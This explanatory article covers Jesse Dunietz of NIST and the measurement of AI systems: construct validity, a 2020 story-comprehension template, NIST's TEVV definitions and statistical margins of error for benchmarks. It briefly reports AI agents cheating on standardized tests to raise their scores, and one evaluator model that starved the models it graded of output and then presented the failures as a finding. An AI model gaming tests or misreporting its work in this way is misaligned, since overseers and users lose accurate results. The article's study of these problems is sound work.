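# Jesse Dunietz on a measurement science for AI evaluation

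## Jesse Dunietz, NIST and what is on record

Jesse Dunietz is a computer scientist who leads the AI Standards and Guidelines Group at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute. He asks what we can learn about an AI system from its test score. He took up this question in 2020, when he was designing tests for programs that read text. In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues, 2020), he and five co-authors argued that a high score gives little assurance of understanding unless the test's designers first worked out what a system should understand.

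A hospital choosing software to summarise patient histories wants to know whether the software will get the order of events right, but it usually has only a percentage from somebody else's benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule used to compare AI systems. Dunietz wrote about this gap between scores and practical use for general readers in MIT Technology Review. His article, *The field of natural language processing is chasing the wrong goal* (2020), called winning the leaderboard "an academic exercise that may not make real-world tools any better". To base its choice on the percentage, the hospital has to infer how well the software will summarise its patient histories, and that inference can be wrong even when every benchmark answer was marked correctly.

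### Career and current role

Dunietz took a bachelor's degree at MIT and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, both in computer science. According to the biography accompanying *Star of the science team*, a story he told as a doctoral student, he was teaching computers to assemble the pieces of a sentence into a coherent interpretation, and he helped found a Carnegie Mellon programme in which graduate students practised explaining their research. A later biography, the OECD's *Jesse Dunietz*, adds research on language processing and linguistic annotation at both universities, at Google and at a small startup. Annotation means labelling texts by hand under written rules, which requires defining a category before anyone can apply it. By mid-2020 he was a researcher at Elemental Cognition, an AI firm in Connecticut and New York, while designing teaching for MIT's Communication Lab and writing about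 science. He then joined the State Department on a fellowship from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), led the department's international work on AI and human rights, and later moved to NIST.

ANSI's *The Standards Lab* (2026), the programme for a July event of the American National Standards Institute, introduced Dunietz as Acting Group Lead. NIST's *AI Standards and Guidelines Group Staff*, as it stood in November, lists him as Group Leader. It names nine people, including him, and some are associates or contractors. The group is part of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory (ITL). According to ANSI, he oversees and takes part in NIST's work on AI standards, and also covers the laboratory's AI frameworks and guidelines, its international engagement on AI and its technical help on AI policy. ANSI does not list running tests on AI models among his duties.

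### Why a measurement institute works on AI

NIST's mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness "by advancing measurement science, standards, and technology". Craig Schlenoff, chief of the institute's AI research, measurement and standards division, used this wording in *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (2026), presented at the same ANSI summit. A buyer and a seller can't do much business over a quantity unless they agree on what it is, how to measure it and how far off the result might be, and this holds for software meant to recognise faces as much as for a steel bar.

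NIST's *AI measurement and evaluation* dates the institute's evaluation of software to the late 1960s, when it began testing automated fingerprint identification, and counts hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems since. Most of them measured accuracy and robustness. Fingerprint identification is comparatively easy to evaluate because the tester can know in advance which prints came from the same finger. NIST is now also investigating how to measure bias, interpretability and transparency, which people define in different ways. It warns that the right way to measure a characteristic can change with the context in which a system operates.

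The "SI" in that page's title stands for "super intelligence". President Trump ordered the federal government to use the term in place of "AI", and Dinner (2026) reported on NASA's rush to comply in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. Terrill (2026) noted in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate. NIST's site also applies the term to older work, including the fingerprint matchers of the 1960s, although the systems and measurements have not changed.

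NIST's publications on AI testing don't bind companies on their own. *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a set of NIST slides for a public webinar, distinguishes guidelines from standards. Guidelines are documents that NIST and other agencies write and offer to private organisations for voluntary use. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's general guide to handling the risks of AI. A standard is a document of rules or guidelines for common use that participants agree on by consensus and a recognised body approves, so NIST can't issue one alone. In the American system, a government agency is one stakeholder among many. NIST does preparatory research, sends experts to the committees and helps people apply the resulting standards. Most of its contributions go to SC 42, the international subcommittee that writes AI standards for use across sectors.

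Two parts of NIST evaluate AI, and their work is easily confused. ITL, where Dunietz works, develops measurement methods, general guidance and standards, and maintains the Risk Management Framework. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial systems. The government formed it in June 2025 by giving the former AI Safety Institute a new name and remit. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with AI developers, some of which give it access to models before release, and it tests for capabilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in cyberattack, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

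The work of CAISI and ITL overlaps. According to NIST's March 2026 update on its AI work, CAISI is writing guidance on how to evaluate models, which sounds like ITL's work, and ITL runs evaluation programmes of its own. One of these, GenAI, tests systems that generate synthetic content against systems that try to detect it. Another, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, is meant to help organisations evaluate the effects of systems they deploy. A statement about what NIST thinks AI evaluations should do may therefore rest on the work of either CAISI or ITL, and Dunietz's group belongs to only one of them.

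### Measurement terms, with a reading test

Suppose a school wants to know how well its ten-year-olds understand what they read. Reading comprehension is the construct, the property the school wants to measure. Nobody can observe comprehension directly, so the school has to operationalize it, which means turning it into something a teacher can observe and score. It might pick six short stories and write five questions on each, with four options per question and a point for each right answer. If an AI company kept those thirty questions fixed and gave them to a dozen models to see which scored highest, it would have a benchmark.

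Now suppose the person who wrote the questions was in a hurry, and in twenty of the thirty the right option just repeats a phrase from the story. One pupil has learned to hunt for matching phrases. She gets all twenty without following the plot, and on the other ten she guesses, so her expected score is

20 + 10 × ¼ = 22.5 out of 30, or 75%.

Guessing changes that number slightly, with a standard deviation of √(10 × ¼ × ¾), or about 1.4 points. If she takes a similar test next week, she will probably score within a couple of points of this week's mark. The test therefore has good reliability, meaning that it gives consistent results when repeated under comparable conditions.

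Her classmate reads slowly but follows every story. He finishes 22 questions, gets them all right and leaves eight blank. The school now has two pupils with about 22 points. Only one of them could retell the stories, and the school can't tell from the marks which one. The test lacks validity, which is the degree to which the evidence supports what somebody concludes from the result. Construct validity is narrower and concerns whether a test measures the construct its designers intended. For the girl at least, this one measures phrase-matching. Testing her a hundred times would fix her average to a fraction of a point but wouldn't help the school learn whether she understands stories.

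Validity depends on the conclusion drawn from a test as well as on the test itself. The girl's mark of 22 is decent evidence that she can find a stated fact on a page, which is useful if the school wants her to look things up, but poor evidence that she could explain why a character ran away from home. Reliability matters too, because if her mark swung between 10 and 28 from week to week, a single result would support almost no conclusion about her.

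Dunietz and his co-authors observed that people who write test questions for machines without much guidance tend to produce simple ones, which a system can answer from cues in the wording.

Metrology is the science of measurement, including definitions, methods and the uncertainty of results. A metrologist given the girl's mark would ask what the school meant by comprehension, how it chose the questions and how much the mark would vary if she sat the test again. The kilogram has an agreed definition, but reading comprehension does not, and neither do most of the abilities that people ascribe to AI systems. NIST has hosted a fortnightly series of talks, the NIST AI metrology colloquia, at which researchers present work on measuring and evaluating AI.

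"Reliability" has a second meaning in this field, which causes confusion. Engineers use it to mean how dependably an AI system performs. Princeton scholars used it that way when they commented on a NIST draft about evaluation. They had scored 14 leading models on twelve reliability metrics, using more than 500 benchmark runs. They reported preliminary findings that the systems were undependable, and said these fitted a growing number of field reports of a gap between benchmark performance and results in deployment. From here on, reliability means the consistency of the measurement unless the text says otherwise.

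### Who wrote what

Dunietz made his fullest signed argument about evaluation in 2020, before he joined NIST, in a paper with five colleagues at Elemental Cognition and an article in MIT Technology Review. The article carries only his name, but he wrote much of it as "we" and credited David Ferrucci, the firm's chief executive, with the four-part scheme for testing whether a machine understands a story.

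All the reports he has signed at NIST have co-authors. NIST's list of his publications, as of March 2026, includes a guide to managing the risks of generative AI, which has eight authors and which NIST produced under an executive order of President Biden. It also includes two editions of *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*, both with him as first author. He wrote the July 2024 edition with Elham Tabassi, Mark Latonero and Kamie Roberts. Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025) made only minor editorial changes. The plan is government policy rather than a personal statement, since the Department of Commerce developed it with the State Department and other agencies and revised the draft after public comment. His NIST profile lists one more report, on synthetic content, with five co-authors.

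Dunietz's slides for the ANSI summit in July 2026, *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, are more personal in form. They describe a pilot project in which NIST writes a full preliminary text and offers it to a standards body. Testing is one of the project's topics, but the slides include little about it and do not cover what makes a test valid. Several of the slides match ones in the March webinar, which has no named presenter. Dunietz also spoke to AAAS fellows in June 2025. The host's notes, in AAAS STPF AI Policy Affinity Group's *Career Chat with Jesse Dunietz (NIST)* (2025), mostly cover the European Union's AI Act and how a lack of risk management standards will make it hard to implement.

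His clearest public remarks on evaluation since joining NIST come from a panel in Washington on 6 May 2026. GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) quoted him as saying that most organisations still deploy older predictive systems, and that the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to measure and evaluate even those. He also asked how to assess evaluations themselves, and gave the example of the GenAI programme, where researchers set deepfake generators against detectors to learn how well the systems perform and to get better at measuring them. This is recognisably his concern from 2020, but a few sentences in a short news report are too little to show whether he would now defend the earlier argument in full.

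The NIST text closest to that argument is an outline on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the institute's collective name for ways of assessing a system. NIST announced it in its own name and listed no authors. Dunietz leads the group that works on AI standards and presents the pilot project that includes the outline, so he very likely contributed to it, but nobody outside NIST can tell which sentences are his. A resemblance to the 2020 paper wouldn't show that he wrote a passage, since anyone trained in measurement would start from the definition. His views on evaluation during his NIST years have to be inferred largely from institutional documents like this one, which primarily state NIST's position.

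Colleagues elsewhere at NIST have published much on measurement, some of it close to his old subject. CAISI's draft *Practices for Automated Evaluations* offers methods to support the validity, transparency and reproducibility of evaluation results, and companion publications cover statistical models for evaluations and monitoring systems after deployment. CAISI staff have also studied how AI agents cheat on standardized tests to raise their scores. In July 2026 NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that it will use exclusive data to grade how models perform in selected areas. CAISI's latest draft, on how to evaluate the "uplift" that people get from AI, is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

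## Define what a test should measure before writing it

By 2020, language programs matched or beat people on several reading benchmarks, but they still made baffling mistakes and did badly on unfamiliar data. Researchers mostly responded by writing harder benchmarks. Dunietz and colleagues doubted that harder questions would help much, because hardly anyone had decided what the questions should be about.

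They began with where the questions came from. Most designers paid people to write questions about a passage and gave them little guidance. SQuAD's designers, whose benchmark research groups then competed on, showed the writers one good and one bad example and encouraged them to use their own wording. A program could often answer the resulting questions by matching words, so later designers asked for questions that needed several sentences of the text, some arithmetic, or common sense, and a few used an existing program to filter out the easy ones. Other teams collected search queries, borrowed school exams or generated questions by algorithm.

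The authors compared the field to a would-be sprinter who trains by "glancing around the gym and adopting any exercises that look hard". Some of the exercises will help, but he picked them for a reason that has little to do with sprinting, so his effort in the gym is poor evidence of how fast he will run. Similarly, a lawyer who needs a fact from a document doesn't care how many steps of inference the program took to reach it. People who write questions also skip whatever seems too obvious to ask. That is reasonable in an exam for pupils, since any pupil who can read knows that a man who has got out of a car is no longer in it, but a program may get this wrong.

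The authors decided what the questions should cover by looking at what people wanted the software for. They accepted that existing tests might be enough for a chatbot that looks up answers in a product manual, but other uses demand more. In MIT Technology Review, Dunietz described how a human reader builds a mental model of the people, places and events in a text, and can then fill in gaps, predict what happens next or work out what would have happened if events had gone differently. He thought automated research assistants and game characters would have to do the same.

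A real medical note in the paper's appendix is a better example than the game characters. A woman treated for breast cancer had tried three hormone drugs and tolerated none of them. She later tried the last one again, and in April 2010 her doctor found her "really doing quite well with tamoxifen". Two weeks later she developed toxicity and stopped taking it. A program that searches the note for a phrase about tamoxifen could easily report that she is fine on it. A doctor who wonders why she isn't on the standard treatment needs to know the order of events and the reason for each change, and so does a company recruiting patients for a trial of a gentler drug.

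The authors concluded that if useful software has to keep track of such things, test designers should list everything there is to track before they write any questions. They can then ask about all of it, including the easy parts. This conclusion holds only for the more demanding uses, and it assumes that somebody can say in advance what a use requires.

### A template for stories

The authors called such a list a template of understanding. It is a set of general questions that a test writer fills in with the people and events of a particular text. They wrote one for short fictional stories. Many documents that people want software to read, such as customer complaints, patient histories and intelligence reports, are stories of a kind. A program also can't look up what happens in a newly invented story.

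The template has four parts, which the authors took from psychological research on what human readers attend to. Spatial questions concern where people and things are. Temporal questions concern what happens and in what order. Causal questions concern how one event mechanically leads to another, and motivational questions concern how the characters' beliefs, desires and emotions lead them to act. Here is a story of three sentences to try it on:

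> Ines left her umbrella in the shop when she set off for the last bus. Halfway up the hill it began to rain. She looked at her watch, kept walking, and got on the bus with her hair dripping.

| Part | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Where is the umbrella when Ines gets on the bus? | In the shop. |
| Temporal | Did the rain start before or after she left the shop? | After, while she was on the hill. |
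| Causal | Why is her hair wet rather than dry? | Rain fell on her, and she had no umbrella to keep it off. |
| Motivational | Why did she keep walking rather than go back for the umbrella? | She thought she would miss the last bus, and she preferred getting wet. |

Few people would ask the spatial question because it looks too silly. The answer to the motivational question isn't in the story, so a reader has to infer it from the glance at the watch and from knowing what happens to people who miss the last bus.

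The authors treated every "why" question as a contrast between what happened and something that might have happened instead, because the right answer depends on the alternative. For example, the last bus doesn't explain why Ines walked rather than ran, but a steep hill might.

A full answer explains, step by step, what happens with and without the umbrella. Because the umbrella is in the shop, nothing covers Ines's head when the rain starts, so her hair gets wet. If she had brought it, it would have covered her head and her hair would have stayed dry. Each step must also be explained, down to general facts such as that umbrellas keep rain off. Annotators write all this out in plain English, and the test writers base their questions on it.

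### The 2020 experiment

To find out whether existing programs could answer such questions, Dunietz and his co-authors took two stories from RACE, a benchmark that uses English learning materials for Chinese school students. In one, a Mr Green is driving in the evening and asks an old man the way to the Sun Hotel. The old man gets in to show him. After twelve miles they stop at the old man's house, and he explains that the hotel is nine miles back. One of RACE's five questions about this story concerns a motive, namely why the old man let the car pass the hotel. The new test covered far more, including who was in the car at each stage, what Mr Green hoped the old man could tell him and why the trick worked.

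One annotator wrote an account of each story using the template and turned every statement in it into a question. The annotator and several others then wrote wrong options, which might reuse words from the story or differ only slightly from the right answer. The team asked for each piece of information at least twice in different words, and counted a group of variants as correct only if the program got every version right. This gave 201 multiple-choice questions in 98 groups, with about five options per question.

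They tested XLNet, a near-state-of-the-art language model that scored nearly 82% on RACE itself, on the questions. Two colleagues with non-technical degrees took the same test.

| | Chance | XLNet | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 15% | 37% | 96% |
| Variant groups | 4% | 20% | 93% |

Nearly all the groups were pairs. If XLNet's success on one version had been independent of its success on the other, it would have got both right about 14% of the time (0.37 × 0.37). If none of its right answers had come from luck or from cues in the wording, the group score would have stayed at 37%. The actual 20% is much closer to 14%, which suggests that many of them did. Elemental Cognition wrote in its summary of the paper that the system could answer just 20% of the questions, but 20% is the share of groups it got entirely right.

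The authors called the test a pilot and saw its multiple-choice format as a stopgap. They acknowledged that picking from a list is easier than the work the software would eventually have to do, and that programs can sometimes do well on such tests without seeing the passage. They had tested only one model, but argued that the others at the top of the leaderboards were too similar to it to do much better.

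A more serious weakness is that the new test differed from RACE in two ways. Its questions covered different content, and its writers designed some wrong options to tempt a program that matches words. XLNet's drop from 82% to 37% could be due as much to the tempting options as to the content, and the team didn't run a version that changed only one of them. The experiment also couldn't show that a program with a high score on the template would be more useful to a doctor or a lawyer, and the whole argument depends on that claim. The result is convincing about the models of 2020, since a gap of more than 70 points between XLNet and two ordinary readers is hard to attribute to chance.

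### Disputes over the template

Whoever chooses what goes into a template also decides what counts as understanding. The authors based their choice on psychology research into what human readers attend to, rather than on their own taste, and presented the four parts as a minimum. They left out a story's message, for example, and its resemblance to other stories. But that research is only indirect evidence of what a legal tool needs. The authors did work through a legal case in which a hunter breaks his wrist on a landowner's crumbling wall and threatens to sue. The case fits the template well, because it matters whether the hunter was on private land, how long the wall had been in disrepair and why he claims he missed the boundary sign. But the authors wrote the case themselves to illustrate the template. A stricter check would be to ask lawyers to list what they need from such accounts and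 see how much of the list the four parts cover.

People can also disagree about the answers. In a small trial with five annotators and twelve stories, the authors found that the annotators mostly agreed on what had happened and gave similar causes. But the annotators divided their explanations into steps differently and sometimes left out facts that seemed self-evident, which the method was meant to capture. Sketching each scene helped them notice where things were. To handle the remaining differences, the authors suggested merging the accounts and weighting each fact by how many annotators had included it. The authors reported only their impressions of the trial, with no figures for agreement.

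The template is of little use beyond stories. A program that repairs software, for example, doesn't need to follow characters' motives. Dunietz and his co-authors wrote that needs vary by application, and they recommended that everyone define the content first and write the questions second. This is harder to do for a general model that people use for both legal advice and code, since nobody can list in advance what all its uses require. It is easier for a hospital buying a summariser, because the hospital knows what a patient history must contain.

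Right answers may not show that a program has a model of the situation at all. The authors largely conceded this for multiple-choice tests, writing that we can assume a good deal about what a person must know to pass one, but not about what a program must know. They preferred to have programs answer in their own words, with human examiners who know the usual shortcuts and ask for the same fact in several ways. They also proposed having judges compare two programs' answers side by side, because people notice omissions more easily that way. Both methods cost more and introduce variability from the judges.

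A program that passes this questioning has only shown that its answers are consistent. That may be all the hospital needs, provided the examiners asked about the right things. Dunietz's article went further and called for testing whether systems "have faithful world models". That is a question about what is inside a program, and correct answers are only indirect evidence of that, no matter how many the program gives.

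### What newer models can do

In the same article, Dunietz judged that models at the time were "nowhere close" to the comprehension people imagine in legal tools and research assistants. That judgment is out of date. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short tasks that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture, tracking something as it moves or recognising obvious sarcasm. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try.

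The tasks come in families of four close variants, much like the groups of 2020, although here a variant can have a different answer. Kelly and colleagues ran every task six times per model and calculated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, and the top five averaged 85.8%. Astra's score is only about five points below its single-try score of 97.8%, whereas asking twice, a far weaker requirement, had nearly halved XLNet's score. If Astra's errors were random, it would have got all sixteen right only about 70% of the time (0.978 to the sixteenth power). It did better because it tended to get a given task right every time or wrong every time.

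None of this tests story comprehension. Errors of visual perception caused 73% of wrong answers, and only two of the 136 families are about cause and effect. On text alone, the top nine models got all sixteen answers right for 83% to 97% of families. About 8% of wrong answers came from a kind of mistake that would have been familiar in 2020, in which the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that the writers had changed.

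The designers also kept a task only if at least one model from an earlier panel had failed it, so the scores probably understate how models do on ordinary easy tasks. Dunietz and his co-authors criticised the habit of choosing questions partly because models fail them, but these designers worked from a list of skills and were deliberately looking for weak spots.

### What newer benchmarks measure

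The complaint about tests still applies even though models have improved. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure. That is better than the 2020 paper would suggest, though some of the definitions may have been written after the test questions. Nearly half of the definitions were of disputed concepts, such as harmlessness. Only 53% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

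More than a quarter of the benchmarks took at least some of their questions from data that was easy to get. Bean and colleagues explained the danger with the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles large numbers. The 2020 paper had made a similar objection to using exams written for people. The reviewers judged GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, to be a generally valid test of school maths, but they were less satisfied with treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning. Models also do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the old ones were in their training data.

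Their first recommendation is to define the phenomenon precisely and state what the definition leaves out, which is close to what Dunietz and his co-authors had asked for. The percentages are approximate. For the 46 papers that two reviewers read, agreement corrected for chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review also missed benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including some that buyers are likely to see.

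Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has compared benchmark scores with performance on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, which Epoch graded against the requirements it sets for employees. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that six models were tested on 11 tasks. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was evaluating so little output that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about those models.

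In November, Hong (2026) reported results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two models in the title roughly tie on Epoch's index, which merges many benchmarks into a single scale, so a manager choosing by the index would have had no reason to prefer either. On the work tasks, however, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead. Neither met the employee standard on any task.

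A seventeen-point difference on a small set of one organisation's tasks may not hold at another organisation, especially where house style affects the grade. Epoch had also dropped a simple chart-making task in October because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so the remaining tasks are harder than its everyday work. Still, the comparison is good evidence that a combined benchmark score can hide a difference that matters to a particular user. It is weaker evidence for the remedy proposed in 2020, since Epoch didn't set out to compare tests that start from a definition with tests that don't. Epoch's grading comes close to that remedy, though, because the staff had to spell out what acceptable work contains.

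Tests based on real work also have limits. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined three benchmarks of economically valuable digital tasks. They expected models that made progress on these benchmarks to become more useful in practice. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, while a real job often includes finding out what the client wants, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that a model could do the whole job.

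## What an AI evaluation can and cannot establish

A hospital that knows what a patient summary must contain can check a summariser in several ways, and each supports a different conclusion. NIST's *Outline* (2025), the plan for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), defines each of these and describes its limits. The definitions are provisional, because NIST still listed the document as a draft outline a year after releasing it in July 2025.

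### Four terms at one hospital

Evaluation means using a documented method to determine, quantitatively or qualitatively, how far something meets documented criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and testing is one of many evaluation methods.

Suppose the hospital's contract requires each summary to fit on one page, list every drug the patient has taken and appear within ten seconds.

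| Term | Meaning in the outline | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Finding out how far a system meets defined criteria | The hospital compares three suppliers, using scores, a trial period and interviews with doctors. |
| Verification | Finding out whether a system meets its specification | The supplier checks the page length, the drug list and the ten seconds. |
| Validation | Finding out whether a system meets the needs of its intended use | The hospital checks whether doctors in its breast clinic can plan treatment from the summaries. |
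| Testing | Measuring defined characteristics by a strict, repeatable procedure | A technician runs 198 old patient histories through the system and marks whether each summary states the current treatment correctly. |

A summariser can pass verification, which checks it against a contract, but fail validation, which checks whether it meets a clinic's needs. If a summary lists tamoxifen but omits that the patient stopped taking it because of toxicity, it meets the contract but misleads the doctor choosing the patient's next drug. The supplier can't validate the system alone, because validation requires knowledge of the use, the setting and the organisation's needs. Verification and validation can both involve tests, so a supplier that reports only that it "tested" the product hasn't told the hospital which of the two it did.

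People in the field still use these words inconsistently. NIST's August 2026 draft on designing assessments, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, invited comments on how to define all four.

### Why the results stay uncertain

To gain assurance about a complicated machine, engineers usually check each part and then how the parts fit together. NIST expects this to be difficult for many AI systems. Nobody can readily analyse the behaviour of the large model inside the summariser, and its training data may be unavailable or too extensive to review. The other parts are also hard to check separately from the model. For example, one program might fetch the notes for the model to condense, and another might then flag urgent items. A small change in what the first program fetches can change the model's mistakes and therefore the flags. The developer also may not know how a hospital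 will use the model, while the hospital, which knows its own needs, lacks the developer's technical insight.

How people use a system also affects its results. During a trial, doctors may read the original notes alongside each AI-written summary and catch its errors. Six months later, on a busy ward, they may read only the summary. The effect on patients could then be quite different, even if the software hasn't changed.

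Results can also go out of date, for example if the hospital adopts a new form for its notes or the supplier updates the model. NIST therefore says that some evaluation plans need continuous or regular re-evaluation. This can require a lot of testing. Eight departments, six kinds of note, five languages and four updates a year make 960 combinations, and testing just 20 histories in each would take 19,200 histories.

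Even a well-run test usually gives only a likelihood. The hospital may learn that the summariser gets treatments right about four times in five, but not whether it will get the next patient's right. Some objectives also can't be defined in measurable terms well enough to verify, and NIST acknowledges that TEVV may never fully address some heavily debated objectives, including some about ethical behaviour.

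A poor choice of what to measure causes a different kind of failure, which NIST illustrates with security. If an organisation judges a system's security only by the security of its model, the findings leave out the infrastructure around the model. A tester could send the hospital's model a thousand malicious prompts and never get it to reveal another patient's data, yet the finished summaries might sit in a log file that every contractor can open. Sending more prompts would make the tester more certain about the model but would not uncover the problem with the log file.

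### Narrow concepts give steadier scores

The hospital wants to know whether a summary is good enough to base treatment on. It could have three senior doctors rate each summary, but they would weigh omissions differently and might change their minds on a second reading. A program that counts how many of the patient's drugs appear by name would return the same count every time, but it would also give a perfect score to the misleading summary about tamoxifen.

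NIST describes a trade-off in how rich a concept evaluators choose to measure. A less rich concept may give more reliable results, but evaluators learn less about the system, and validity suffers. They can also leave the concept abstract, for example by surveying users about their satisfaction instead of computing it from detailed metrics. NIST thinks this is often worthwhile, but warns that it can cost more, take longer and reduce precision, reliability and even validity.

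The hospital can ease this trade-off by hiring more raters or training them on shared examples, which makes a rich judgement more consistent. The 2020 template of understanding eased it differently, by splitting a broad concept into many specific questions that were easier to mark.

### What a report must disclose

NIST wants reports on AI evaluations to explain their methods more fully than reports in other areas may need to, so that different readers interpret the results in the same way. Under the outline, evaluators should state:

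- how they set the objectives, and with whose input;
- how they defined, operationalized and measured each characteristic;
- whether they followed appropriate procedures throughout;
- what they could and couldn't measure;
- how accurate, generalizable and uncertain the results are;
- which features of the setting affected the results;
- how far the results will still apply as time passes or conditions change;
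- why they made their main choices, such as putting one objective ahead of another.

The claim "78% accurate" in a supplier's brochure includes none of this information. Some of it takes judgement to supply, but anyone who knows the number of test questions can make a first estimate of the uncertainty.

### How far off a score of 78% might be

Say the summariser stated the current treatment correctly for 78% of the 198 histories. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of such a score, where p is the share of right answers and n the number of questions:

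√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.78 × 0.22 / 198) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.8 points, on either side of the estimate, so it runs from roughly 72% to 84%. Halving its width would take four times as many histories.

The formula treats the 198 histories as independent random draws from a larger population. The hospital can come close to this by drawing at random from last year's records, and the interval then describes last year's patients. If the technician picked the tidiest records, the true rate could easily lie outside the interval. Public benchmarks are harder to interpret because their designers seldom draw questions at random from any real collection. Miller assumes the questions come from a hypothetical, infinite population.

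The margin of error also depends on whether the answers are independent. If the technician had asked six questions about each of 33 patients, one badly organised record could make all six answers about that patient wrong. If the answers about each patient were always all right or all wrong, the hospital would in effect have only 33 observations and a margin of about 14 points. Miller found that allowing for such clusters tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions per passage. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) cites work by Bowyer and colleagues showing that intervals of this type also fail on small benchmarks.

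### Comparing two systems

Suppose a second summariser gets 142 of the 198 histories right and the first gets 154, a gap of about six points. If the hospital treats the scores as two separate samples, the gap has a standard error of 4.4 points and a margin of error of 8.5 points, so the second summariser might be just as good. But both systems read the same histories, and a confusing history is probably hard for both. A paired comparison uses the difference between the systems on each history, which removes much of the variation caused by this shared difficulty.

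Suppose the systems disagree on only 20 histories, with the first right on 16 and the rival on 4. The standard error of the gap falls to 2.2 points, and the interval runs from about 2 to 10 points in favour of the first system. If they disagree on 60 histories, split 36 to 24, both systems' total scores stay the same, but the margin of error is 7.6 points and the interval includes zero again. The hospital can't distinguish these cases using only two published percentages, so it needs each system's answers to the individual questions.

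Repeating the test can help too, since a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the effect on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. For the gap between a typical pair of models to be statistically significant, it must be about 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over repeated answers. Averaging does much less for a single model's score. On one coding benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* attributed between 59% and 95% of the variance in scores, depending on the model, to differences between questions, which repeating the test cannot remove.

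Leaderboards often rank models on score gaps too small to distinguish them reliably. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 pairwise rankings on a public leaderboard and found that 11 fell short of a conventional standard for telling two models apart. On a benchmark of 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs in the top ten also fell short. Comparing many models produces more false positives. If 22 models were equally good, a test with a 5% error rate would wrongly find a difference in about 12 of the 231 possible pairs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, therefore combined pairing with a correction for the number of comparisons.

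### NIST AI 800-3

Some of Dunietz's NIST colleagues have addressed the sampling assumption in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3). The paper distinguishes two quantities that people report as one percentage. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions similar to them.

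Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different margins of error. If a model gave identical answers on every run, one run would establish its benchmark accuracy exactly, but its generalized accuracy would remain uncertain because other questions might be harder. The simple formula includes the uncertainty from the choice of questions, so its interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

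The report's preferred tool is a generalized linear mixed model, which other fields use routinely but AI evaluators seldom do. It estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. In a simple version, the chance p of a right answer follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty,

and the difficulties come from a bell curve. An AI model with ability 1 would then have a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2.

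Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, the methods they used gave similar accuracy estimates for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. For generalized accuracy, the simple formula gave the widest intervals, averaging over repeated runs gave narrower ones and the mixed model gave the narrowest. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a developer could truthfully claim that its model scored higher on the benchmark without having shown that it is better at that kind of question.

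The method also yielded information about the questions. Chemistry was particularly hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how much difficulty the models had. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. But their answers to a given table question were more consistent from run to run than their answers to a given fallacy question. The averages don't show that difference, which would matter to a buyer who needs the same answer every time.

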